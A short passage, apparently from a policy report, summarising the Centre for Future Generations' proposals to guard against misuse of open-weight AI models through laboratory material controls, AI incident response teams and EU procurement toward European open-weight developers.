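For this reason, the Centre for Future Generations also wants governments to prepare for misuse that no release policy will prevent. It proposes tighter controls on laboratory equipment and on the materials needed for biological and chemical weapons, as well as national teams to detect and respond to AI-related incidents. In *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, it combines these defences with a plan to direct some of the EU's public procurement, worth about €2 trillion a year, towards European developers of open-weight models. Unlike safeguards inside a model,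 controls on laboratory materials can be strengthened by governments after the weights are released.
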